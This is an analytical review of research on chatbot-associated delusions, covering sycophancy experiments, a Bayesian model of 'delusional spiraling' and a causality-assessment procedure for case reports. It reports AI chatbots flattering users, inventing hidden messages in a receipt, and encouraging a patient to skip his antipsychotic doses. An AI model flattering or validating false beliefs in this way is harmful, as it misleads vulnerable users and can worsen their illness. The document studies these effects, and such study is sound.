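Both studies can show that patients' delusions changed, but not whether more people were becoming ill, because each sought a similar number of patients from every decade. This limit matters more here than the studies' size. According to Mind Hacks' *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008), the Slovenian team picked ten records from every ten-year period. Cannon and Kramer also sampled by decade and aimed for roughly equal numbers. Even if television had doubled the number of psychotic people in Ljubljana, the Slovenian team would still have picked ten records per decade.

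### Internet delusions and the Truman Show

A case report from 1997 describes a man who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. In 2005 Vaughan Bell and colleagues described four patients with internet delusions. The patients either used the internet to explain strange experiences, such as hearing voices, or believed that someone was persecuting them through it. A member of the research group wrote in Mind Hacks' *Internet delusions* (2005) that patients can test beliefs about technology more easily than beliefs about spirits, whose powers have no fixed limits. In one of the cases, the patient and clinician used the internet together to test the delusion's predictions, and disproved it.

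The best evidence that some delusions only borrow their content from technology comes from people who had barely used it. Bokhari and colleagues cite several reports of patients with internet delusions who had no experience of the internet or computers. *Ever-present threats from information technology*, which introduced a scale for "cyber-paranoia", likewise finds that almost all the published cases involved people who knew little about the technology. A website cannot influence someone who has never seen it, although news and gossip about it can. The same reasoning applies to AI-themed delusions in patients with no recorded chatbot use.

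The Truman Show delusion has a similar origin. In the 1998 film, a man discovers that his whole life is a television programme and that everyone around him is an actor. In 2012, Joel Gold and Ian Gold described five patients who believed this about themselves and mentioned the film. The Golds regard the delusion as a mixture of the familiar themes of persecution, grandeur and the sense that ordinary events refer to oneself. They argue that delusions vary in their details but share a few universal motifs. The film plainly supplied the content of these patients' delusions. It probably did not make them ill, though five cases cannot show whether any of them would have stayed well without seeing it.

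A 2011 case series of three Israeli patients is harder to fit into this account. Bokhari and colleagues report that the patients had no psychiatric history, and that loneliness or a recent loss and inexperience with technology were common factors. Their psychoses involved intense relationships with strangers online. The internet was more than a theme in these cases, because someone at the other end could reply. Three patients are far too few to establish a cause, but the series shows that "technology-themed" can describe a patient who is talking to someone through a machine as well as one who has a belief about the machine.

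### The Los Angeles cohort

The largest modern study comes from a day programme for psychotic disorders at the University of California, Los Angeles. Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, read the psychiatric notes of all 228 adults who attended between December 2016 and May 2024. The notes recorded delusions in 201 of them, and 104 of those (51.7%) had at least one involving new technology.

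Forty patients believed that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi. About a quarter of those with technology delusions had delusions involving social media, like the man who believed he received special messages in his Spotify playlists. Twenty-one believed there were hidden cameras, microphones or other devices around them, and 11 had a version of the Truman Show delusion. Ordinary glitches and updates often triggered suspicion. One patient became wary when his router reset twice, and another when the Twitter app on her phone changed its name to X.

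Technology delusions also became more common over the study period. The odds that a patient had one rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. Odds are the number of patients with such a delusion divided by the number without, so if 40 in 100 patients had one in a given year, a 15% rise would mean about 43 in 100 the next year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 31% a year. Over eight years, that range runs from almost no change to odds nearly nine times as high.

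Burns and colleagues point out that staff may have asked about technology more often as they became aware of it, which is the Schneider problem again. They report 104 patients with technology delusions in the text, but their table of patient characteristics lists 77 with them and 154 without, for a total of 231 patients instead of 228. It is unclear which count they used for the trend. The patients all had stable housing, mostly had insurance and were not actively using drugs, so they do not represent everyone with psychosis.

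This study is mainly useful as a baseline for chatbots. It has no separate category for them, and it ended a year before the wave of reports in 2025. If technology themes were already becoming more common from 2016, some increase in AI themes was to be expected even if chatbots were harmless. But everyone in the programme already had a psychotic disorder, so the study, like the hospital records, can show what share of patients had a certain kind of delusion but not whether technology caused anyone's disorder.

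### Why a chatbot might be different

The psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson use this history to argue that *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. They write that people with psychosis have built the media of every era into their delusions, believing they received special messages from the radio, then the television, then websites. In their view, chatbots are the latest such medium, and the clinical problem is still that the patient finds meaning and intention where there is none.

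Their case is strong against treating AI-themed delusions as a new disease just because the theme is new. Psychiatrists have made that mistake before, when some argued that internet delusions were a new form of delusion and one group suggested that delusions about implanted chips might be a disorder specific to modern culture. Bokhari and colleagues report that later authors have mostly seen both as variants of older types.

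However, Carlbring and Andersson do not conclude that chatbots are safe. They accept that interactivity may change the risk, since books and films do not converse. Others give this difference more weight. Hudon and Stip say chatbots differ from earlier technology in giving continuous feedback that depends on what the user says, mirroring the user's emotions, and being constantly available. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, a 2026 study of court decisions, calls continuous dialogue a qualitatively different feature of the technology.

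A radio station sends the same words to every listener, so a woman who thinks the newsreader is speaking to her personally is mistaken. A chatbot does write its messages in response to the individual user, so a user who thinks a message was written for him is right, though he may be wrong about what wrote it and whether it is true. One of the Los Angeles patients believed that Instagram was responding to her thoughts in real time. A chatbot does respond in real time to any thoughts the user types, and it can agree with them and add to them.

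The rest of the reply still needs proof that an answer strengthens a false belief more than a one-way broadcast or a night of brooding alone would, and that the stronger belief makes people ill or more ill. Hudon and Stip say that they are offering hypotheses and make no causal claims. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design*, write that chatbots "appear to amplify" psychotic thinking, which fairly describes the reports but leaves the cause open. Interactivity makes the output claim possible, which it never was for radio. It also makes the belief and illness claims more plausible, but doesn't establish either.

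The sceptical account also has a weakness, which Bokhari and colleagues admit about their own review. If every new theme counts as confirmation that delusions follow technology, no delusion could count against the idea. They suggest that researchers should predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies. That would test whether themes follow technology, but not whether more people become ill because of it.

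### Changed themes or added cases

Suppose that before chatbots existed, a clinic saw 100 new cases of psychosis a year, 40 of them with delusions about surveillance. The table shows two invented versions of a later year, when chatbots are popular.

| New cases in a year | Before chatbots | After: themes change | After: cases are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance theme | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| AI theme | 0 | 20 | 20 |
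| Other themes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 110 |

In the first version, 20 people who would have had a delusion about surveillance have one about AI instead, and no additional people become ill. In the second, ten people have a delusion about AI instead of surveillance, and another ten become ill because of a chatbot. Doctors see 20 patients with AI-themed delusions in both versions, so the theme alone can't show which version is true or which patients would otherwise have been well.

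Classifying delusions by theme can also miss cases in which a chatbot contributed. If a chatbot agrees with a man for a month that his wife is unfaithful, he may develop a delusion of jealousy whose content has nothing to do with AI. He would be counted under "other themes", although the chatbot may have contributed more to his delusion than to that of someone who believes ChatGPT is spying on him.

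In principle, the total number of new cases, or incidence, could distinguish the two versions. But a clinic that expects 100 cases will often see ten more or ten fewer by chance, so an increase to 110 in a single clinic is weak evidence. Researchers would need figures from many clinics and would need to rule out other reasons for an increase, such as a growing population or more cannabis use. A flat total would not fully rule out an effect of chatbots, since a fall in some other cause could offset the cases they added.

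Incidence also follows a different pattern if chatbots only make people ill sooner. Suppose the clinic normally sees 100 cases a year, and each year chatbots make ten people ill who would otherwise have become ill the year after. The clinic would see 110 cases in the first year. From the second year on, it would gain ten early cases but lose the ten it had already seen, so the total would return to 100. If those ten people would otherwise never have become ill, the total would stay at 110. A one-year increase is therefore ambiguous, and a lasting increase is better evidence of illness that would not otherwise have occurred.

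Severity can change while incidence stays the same. If the clinic still has 100 new patients but they spend longer in hospital, or more of them act dangerously on their beliefs, chatbots may be worsening illness that would have occurred anyway. The fair comparison is between all new patients before chatbots became common and all new patients afterward. Comparing patients who have AI-themed delusions with the rest could mislead, because the kind of person who now develops such a delusion may have had longer stays even before chatbots.

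Speed of onset is another clue. If a delusion only borrows its content from technology, there is no reason to expect it to develop faster from first suspicion to fixed delusion, whereas a chatbot that answers at all hours might speed this up. But stimulants and mania can also cause rapid onset. Onset may also look faster in chatbot cases because the records are better. Chat logs date every message, while older case histories depend on what patients and relatives remembered.

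For an individual patient, the most useful evidence is specific content that can be traced to the chatbot, as the name "Breakers" might be for Eugene Torres. A general AI theme does not count, since anyone can pick that up from the news. Tausk's order of events also helps. A patient who felt watched for months before deciding that an AI was responsible looks like a case of borrowing, at least in how the illness began, while one whose first strange idea appeared in the middle of a long chatbot conversation needs a closer look. Doctors could never properly trace a delusion's content to radio, because everyone heard the same broadcast and the personal details had to come from somewhere else. A chatbot log may contain those details and show when they first appeared and whether the user or the chatbot wrote them.

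## Specifying how a chatbot could strengthen a false belief

A chat log can show that the chatbot introduced a detail, but the user might have come to believe something similar anyway. Finding out whether the chatbot made a difference requires an account of how its messages could change a belief, specific enough to test on people. Five mechanisms come up repeatedly in the literature: the chatbot agrees too readily; it mirrors and elaborates the user's ideas; it carries its earlier endorsements into later replies; it moves from fictional role-play to apparent fact while seeming to have a mind; and some users are unusually easy to influence. The evidence is very uneven. Thousands of people have taken part in randomised experiments on agreement, while the evidence on role-play is mostly case accounts.

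### Agreement, and the training that produces it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a chatbot after its basic language training. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether a response is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. If users like agreement, the signals based on their preferences reward it even when the user is wrong.

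On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered users, as well as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

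OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. User ratings were a poor safeguard because they measured the same approval that training had rewarded too heavily.

This is good evidence for part of the output claim, since it shows how training on approval can change what a chatbot writes to someone who is angry or in doubt. It does not show what those users came to believe. The update was live for only about four days, so it cannot by itself explain a delusion that grew over several weeks. Attributing a particular case to the update requires checking the dates of the messages.

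Ordinary versions are agreeable too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or did not. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The affirming replies left people more convinced that they were in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or put things right.

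Everyone in these experiments received either affirming or critical replies, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from affirmation raising people's certainty and how much from criticism lowering it. Feeling surer of having been right in a family quarrel is also much less extreme than having a delusion.

Users seem to mark chatbots down for disagreement more than they mark them up for extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one with no special instructions, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. People were least satisfied with the accuracy-first version and rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. But they rated the version with no special instructions about as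 highly as the two sycophantic ones. In a larger experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people considered an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Training on approval may therefore make chatbots agreeable by default without making them steadily more so.

### Mirroring and elaboration

Augustin and colleagues treat mirroring as separate from sycophancy because a chatbot can adopt a user's vocabulary and tone while disagreeing with the user. They cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the chatbot adapted its language mainly in response to the user's first message, while users shifted towards the chatbot's language more gradually. This is evidence that the chatbot influenced users' wording in real conversations, but a user can adopt a chatbot's pronouns without accepting its claims.

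Elaboration goes further, because it gives the user new material. Augustin and colleagues cite press reports of a man who asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The chatbot first responded with sycophancy, praising his eye and agreeing that the receipt needed a full analysis. It then elaborated, claiming to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. He had only asked whether there was anything to find, and the chatbot gave him specific things to believe, some drawn from his own life.

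*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that content matters more than praise. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people, and Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to validate their view, or a chatbot told to question it, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated two components of sycophancy by having some chatbots give facts and others simply validate or disagree.

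Sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. In the third experiment, the one-sided facts mainly accounted for the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Praise may therefore keep a user talking while one-sided facts strengthen the belief, so a doctor or lawyer who searches a transcript for flattery could miss the statements that strengthened it.

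Length may add to the effect. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which longer answers raised users' confidence without improving accuracy. But political arguments draw on public facts, many of them true, whereas the analysis of the receipt was invented. Researchers cannot ethically give frightened people fabricated evidence of a plot against them to see whether they believe it, so extending the findings on political attitudes to delusions has to rest on weaker evidence.

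### Persistence within and between conversations

A chatbot's early endorsements stay in its context, and Morrin and colleagues give an example of how far a conversation can drift as a result. When Anthropic let two copies of its model Claude 4 talk freely to each other, 90 to 100% of the conversations moved to spiritual or meditative themes within about 30 turns, although nobody had trained the model to do this. Each copy's output was the other's input, so a slight leaning could grow as the conversation went on. No human took part in these conversations or in the simulated ones about the missed lunch.

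Memory extends the process to new conversations. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. Agreement tended to rise with the context, and it rose most with a memory profile of the user, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more strongly only when they could infer it from the context. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in its own product in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

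These findings concern what chatbots write, and their importance for belief depends on whether users mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose a man begins to doubt his theory about a neighbour and opens a new chat for a fresh opinion. If the chatbot's memory feature has added a summary of the theory to the context, the new reply may largely repeat the old one. The man thinks two separate conversations have supported him, although the second depended on the first. Morrin and colleagues hypothesise that recalling earlier themes makes a chatbot seem more reliable.

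### Role-play and the appearance of a mind

A chatbot normally starts as a helpful assistant, but a user can lead it into another role, deliberately or without noticing. Suppose a woman asks for a detective story about a spy who lives next door, gives the spy her neighbour's name, and later asks what he is planning. She may now be asking about the real man, while the chatbot continues the story in the same confident prose. Nothing in the context shows that the story has ended unless someone writes that it has.

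There is little evidence that such games turn into beliefs. In the experiments on sycophancy, people discussed politics, personal conflicts or practical decisions, so those experiments didn't test role-play. A transcript can show that a conversation moved from fiction to claims about reality, but a person who is already becoming deluded may choose stories that fit the delusion.

Researchers know more about the effect of a chatbot's human-like manner. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants warm, informal replies and others neutral, machine-like replies that took the same position. In a separate experiment, they told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the identical reply came from an AI. Neither the tone nor the stated source significantly changed how much affirmation convinced people that they were in the right. Affirmation had a larger effect on people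 who thought the adviser was more objective. This fits the earlier finding that a chatbot's apparent intelligence sways people more than its apparent consciousness.

Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may do little, since a machine can seem more impartial than a friend. Quiet agreement is harder to spot than obvious flattery. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports that participants in one study often found a chatbot more authentic when it subtly moved towards their opinion in a neutral tone.

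But Cheng and colleagues tested the manner of a single reply about an imagined conflict, which is weak evidence about someone who has spent months in a romance with a chatbot and may keep coming back for its warmth. And if a user's delusion is that the chatbot is conscious, the belief that it has a mind is already what needs explaining.

### What the user brings

The same chatbot reply can amuse one person and convince another. Augustin and colleagues summarise two possible reasons from research on psychosis. Some people with psychosis jump to conclusions, deciding on less evidence than others would want. Some also over-attribute intentions, so they see a coincidence as something somebody arranged. A person with both tendencies might decide from one odd reply that the chatbot was deliberately sending them a message.

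Early in a psychotic illness, people can go through a "delusional mood", in which something important seems about to be revealed. Ordinary things, such as a number that keeps appearing on clocks, feel personally meaningful. A chatbot can supply an explanation as soon as the person asks. Morrin and colleagues think some people may turn to a chatbot for reassurance because illness is making the world frightening and unpredictable. In those cases, the illness would be causing the chatbot use, at least at first, rather than resulting from it.

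Isolation matters here as it does in folie à deux, and Olisaeloka and colleagues add that users share odd ideas more readily with a chatbot because they fear judgement less. A grieving person also has a reason to want one particular answer. Pierre and colleagues reported the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, so grief was one of several possible influences.

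Drugs may affect how much weight people give to what a chatbot tells them. Early cases included people taking amphetamine-type stimulants and patients with Parkinson's disease on medicines that mimic the brain chemical dopamine. Morrin and colleagues find a drug effect plausible but say these patients' online habits and existing vulnerability probably confound the pattern.

Most of the research on reasoning biases involved people with a psychotic illness. Augustin and colleagues warn that previously healthy users may have more in common with people drawn into cults or conspiracy theories. The risk factors also come largely from cases, with no comparison group of lonely, grieving or sleepless users who stayed well.

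### The arithmetic of agreement

A user can become confident in a false idea without any unusual bias. Suppose someone gives an idea a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. If they treat each agreement from a chatbot as doubling the odds, ten agreements raise the odds to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

Doubling is correct only if the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with the idea when it is true as when it is false, and only if each agreement is independent of the others. If the chatbot is equally likely to agree either way, its agreement carries no information, and the correct probability after ten agreements is still 1%. The table adds a case in between, in which the chatbot agrees with 95% of true ideas and 90% of false ones.

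| Agreements | User doubles the odds each time | Correct answer if it agrees with 95% of true and 90% of false ideas | Correct answer if it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 7 | 56% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 1.7% | 1% |

Even the 1.7% is too high if the ten agreements came from one conversation, because the later replies drew on the earlier ones. An objection from such a chatbot is much stronger evidence than an agreement. It objects to 5% of true ideas and 10% of false ones, so one objection should halve the odds that the idea is true.

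The mechanisms change different parts of this calculation. Sycophancy makes agreement less informative, memory makes repeated agreements less independent, and an air of expertise may lead the user to give each one more weight. Someone who jumps to conclusions might triple the odds with each agreement, and would then pass 50% at the fifth instead of the seventh.

### How a rational user can still be misled

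*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether perfect reasoning would protect a user. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who always updates their beliefs by the correct amount, given their assumptions about the source of the evidence.

The simulated user has to decide between two possibilities, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts at 50%. In each round, the user voices one of the two with a probability equal to their current belief in it, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way. With probability π, it gives whichever report best supports what the user has just said, even if it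 has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and reports truthfully.

Each report therefore multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. The researchers counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. A user who starts at 50% needs 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth to reach that level.

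They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of all conversations spiraled. Nothing the user hears then depends on the truth, so the user tends to end up believing whichever side they happened to voice first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level of π above zero. False evidence therefore explained only part of the effect, and feedback from the user's opinion to the next piece of evidence explained more of it.

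Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not prevent them, because the chatbot could still choose which true statements to report. An impartial report supports the false view 40% of the time, but at least one of two pieces of evidence does so 64% of the time. When a user voices the false view, a sycophantic chatbot can therefore usually find something true to support it. For example, if one headline reports no link between vaccines and autism and another reports a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot, the chatbot can mention only the reaction to a user who is worried about vaccines.

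Warning the user also made spirals much rarer at every level of π. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it does so (π), and estimates both π and the truth as the conversation goes on. Spirals were still more common than the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards, because the chatbot agreed so constantly that the user could detect its sycophancy. When a warned user talked to a truth-only chatbot, spirals stayed above the baseline from 0.2 upwards. The truthful chatbot misled warned users even more than the inventing one did, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

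The model shows that even a careful, rational person could be misled in this way. It is much less informative about how often this happens to real people. Its users learn about the world only through the chatbot, whereas a real user can ask a pharmacist. They also start by giving the false belief a 50% chance of being true, which is high for the kind of idea found in delusions. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the number of spirals without changing the pattern. They also describe the ideal user as an upper limit on how robust people could be. That claim is too strong for the unwarned user, who trusts the chatbot completely, because a real person who ignores half of what it writes or loses interest after ten minutes might do better.

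The model can show even less about patients. A simulated user who is 99% confident would still change their mind after enough contrary evidence, unlike someone with a delusion. The model also leaves out sleep loss, mood and fear. It supports one step in the belief claim, that selective agreement can produce false confidence, but doesn't address the illness claim.

### Testing the prediction on people

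Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make a similar mathematical argument. If a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user states, the average belief across many users doesn't change, but each user becomes surer of the hypothesis they started with. They tested this with a classic puzzle in which participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess "increasing by two", but in this version the rule was that all three numbers are even.

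The researchers assigned 557 people to one of five versions of GPT-5.1. After the first sequence, participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then gave them another sequence, for three rounds in all. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 2, 8, 14, which doesn't.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
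|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Gave examples against the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Gave examples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Had no instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of people found the rule. People who used the ordinary chatbot did no better than those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

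The gap in confidence between people given random sequences and those using the ordinary chatbot was 62 points, but the ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about five. Nearly all the difference arose because random examples sharply lowered people's confidence in a wrong guess. The chatbot's main effect was to keep people from seeing examples that contradicted their guess. More people in the random group dropped out before the final rating (16% against 2% in the group with confirming examples), though that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

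This plausibly describes what happens when someone talks to a chatbot instead of a sceptical friend. But the task took about five minutes, nobody had a stake in the answer, and every example was true. A guess about three numbers is also much easier to give up than a delusion.

### Compared with no chatbot at all

Much of the evidence that sycophancy strengthens beliefs compares an agreeable chatbot with a challenging one. Someone judging a case may instead need to know how the user would have fared without a chatbot, and the results of that comparison are less alarming. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, even Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard chatbots on political attitudes. Effects appeared when researchers told the chatbot to agree or disagree.

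Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the main counter-evidence. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved choices away from that leaning, and people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. The team had surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82% predicted the opposite effect on choices.

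Extra sycophancy weakened this benefit, so it did influence people. But even the more sycophantic chatbot did not push them significantly further towards their initial leaning than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the bias.

Naveed and Fain found something similar in November 2026. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four chatbots. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, 3.6% with the ordinary one, and 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic one, which doesn't fit the simple idea that more agreement means more confidence. The discussions averaged fewer than four exchanges, and the overall test for falls in confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

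These results count against the idea that ordinary chatbots generally make people more extreme, but they are less reassuring about delusions. In an investment task, a chatbot can supply relevant information, some of which will contradict the user. It has no information about a neighbour's street lamp beyond what the user has typed, so there may be nothing useful to outweigh its agreement. An average can also hide rare harm. If a chatbot badly misled one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,500 people would probably include no such user.

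### When chatbots correct false beliefs

Other experiments have used chatbots to weaken false beliefs. Morrin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Costello and colleagues in which multi-turn conversations produced lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories, compared with a single fact-check. Meyer and colleagues got similar results with a chatbot modelled on "street epistemology", a method of asking people how they know their beliefs are true.

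These trials are evidence that talking to a chatbot about a strange belief doesn't necessarily strengthen it. They also support part of the belief claim, because they show that chatbots can change firmly held beliefs. Whether a belief gets stronger or weaker seems to depend on what the chatbot says and how its makers have set it up. This fits the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which disagreeable chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme.

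The trials do not show that a chatbot could argue a patient out of a delusion. A popular conspiracy theory makes claims about public events, so a chatbot can cite published evidence against it that the believer may never have heard. There is no such published evidence about a private belief, such as a man's belief that his mother is spying on him through the printer. If the belief is already a delusion, counter-evidence is by definition unlikely to change it. Researchers can also keep a chatbot arguing for the length of a trial, but a user at home can tell it to stop.

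## Judging a single case report

Experiments can measure how chatbots affect people on average, but a doctor or a court has to decide whether a chatbot affected one particular person. Doctors face the same difficulty when a patient falls ill after starting a new medicine. They can't observe what would have happened without the drug, so they ask a fixed series of questions and grade how likely it is that the drug caused the illness.

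*Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) describes the two most widely used methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala, sorts cases into categories. A reaction is "probable" if the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely and the patient's response to stopping the drug makes sense. It is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but a disease or another drug could also explain it. "Certain" has stricter criteria, including a recognised kind of reaction and, if necessary, a return of symptoms when the patient takes the drug again. A case with too little information is "unassessable". The Naranjo scale awards points for the answers to ten questions.

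Either method has to be adapted for chatbots, because a chatbot has no dose in milligrams and no blood level, and it writes different text for each user. People also seldom start a medicine because of the symptom they later blame on it, whereas someone may talk to a chatbot all night because a delusion is already forming. But the basic logic still applies, and others have used it too. *Digital Adverse Events*, for example, proposes that name for psychological harms that follow the use of digital systems, and defines them by timing, not by cause.

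### The procedure

The diagnosis comes first. Someone has to examine the patient, or read the notes of a doctor who did, to find out whether the belief was fixed and to look for signs of mania, intoxication or delirium (confusion caused by a physical illness). The diagnosis may change later. In a Danish case report from August 2026, doctors treated a student in his twenties for psychosis and considered two diagnoses. They settled on a manic episode with psychotic symptoms only months later, when they learned from his chat log how grandiose he had been.

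The next step is to compare the date of the first symptom with the date heavy chatbot use began. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered treatment. He only later started spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. Heavy chatbot use therefore cannot have started his illness, but it may have prolonged it, because Noah agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic.

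If heavy chatbot use and symptoms begin together, the use may itself be a symptom. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who worked on the case report by Pierre and colleagues, compares this to a patient of his who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers don't cause the mania.

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that doctors take a "technological history" to get the dates right. Doctors would ask which chatbots the person uses, for how long and how late at night, how attached the person is to them, and whether the chatbots' output has influenced important decisions. Message times, prescriptions, work rotas and sleep trackers are more reliable than memory.

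The third step is to list other possible causes. Hudon and Stip name established risk factors, including inherited risk, childhood trauma, cannabis and other drugs, disturbed sleep and isolation. Prescribed stimulants, anabolic steroids and fever also belong on the list, as do antidepressants, which can bring on mania in some people. Each drug needs a dose, and every item needs a date, because something that has been present for years explains a sudden change less well than something that began that week.

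The fourth step is to obtain the full chat log, with the patient's consent. As *The Parallel Consultation* points out, patients may admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. The log should include other conversations, saved memories and any standing instructions the user wrote, since all can affect a reply. Someone should copy the log early. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas agreed a safety plan with their patient that included deleting his chat history, which was sensible treatment but would destroy evidence.

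An assessor who has the chat log can split the belief into its elements and check whether each one appears first in the user's messages, first in the chatbot's, or in neither. The assessor should also record where the chatbot objected to the belief and where it endorsed it. Careful reading is usually enough for a single case, though researchers can also analyse the order of messages statistically across many logs.

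The last step is to examine withdrawal from the chatbot and re-exposure to it, along with everything else that changed at the same time. The 19-year-old improved over about three months, while he cut down his chatbot use, joined a social group and received his antipsychotic by injection, so he could no longer skip doses. His stability closely followed the injections.

Re-exposure to a suspected cause can mislead even when that cause is a drug. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient who became depressed again after returning to a higher dose of a diabetes medicine. The doctors treated this as supporting evidence rather than confirmation, because an estimated quarter of the drug from the earlier exposure was still in the patient's body. A delusion can similarly persist after a conversation ends. Deliberately re-exposing someone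 recovering from psychosis to a chatbot would also be unethical, so in chatbot cases re-exposure happens only by accident and usually alongside other changes.

### Pierre and colleagues' patient

Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman, Ms. A, who arrived at hospital agitated and disorganised, with pressured speech and racing ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. Doctors examined her in person, so there is little doubt that she was psychotic. They were less sure which illness she had. They discharged her with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" while still considering bipolar disorder, and Pierre and colleagues favour either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but no previous mania or psychosis.

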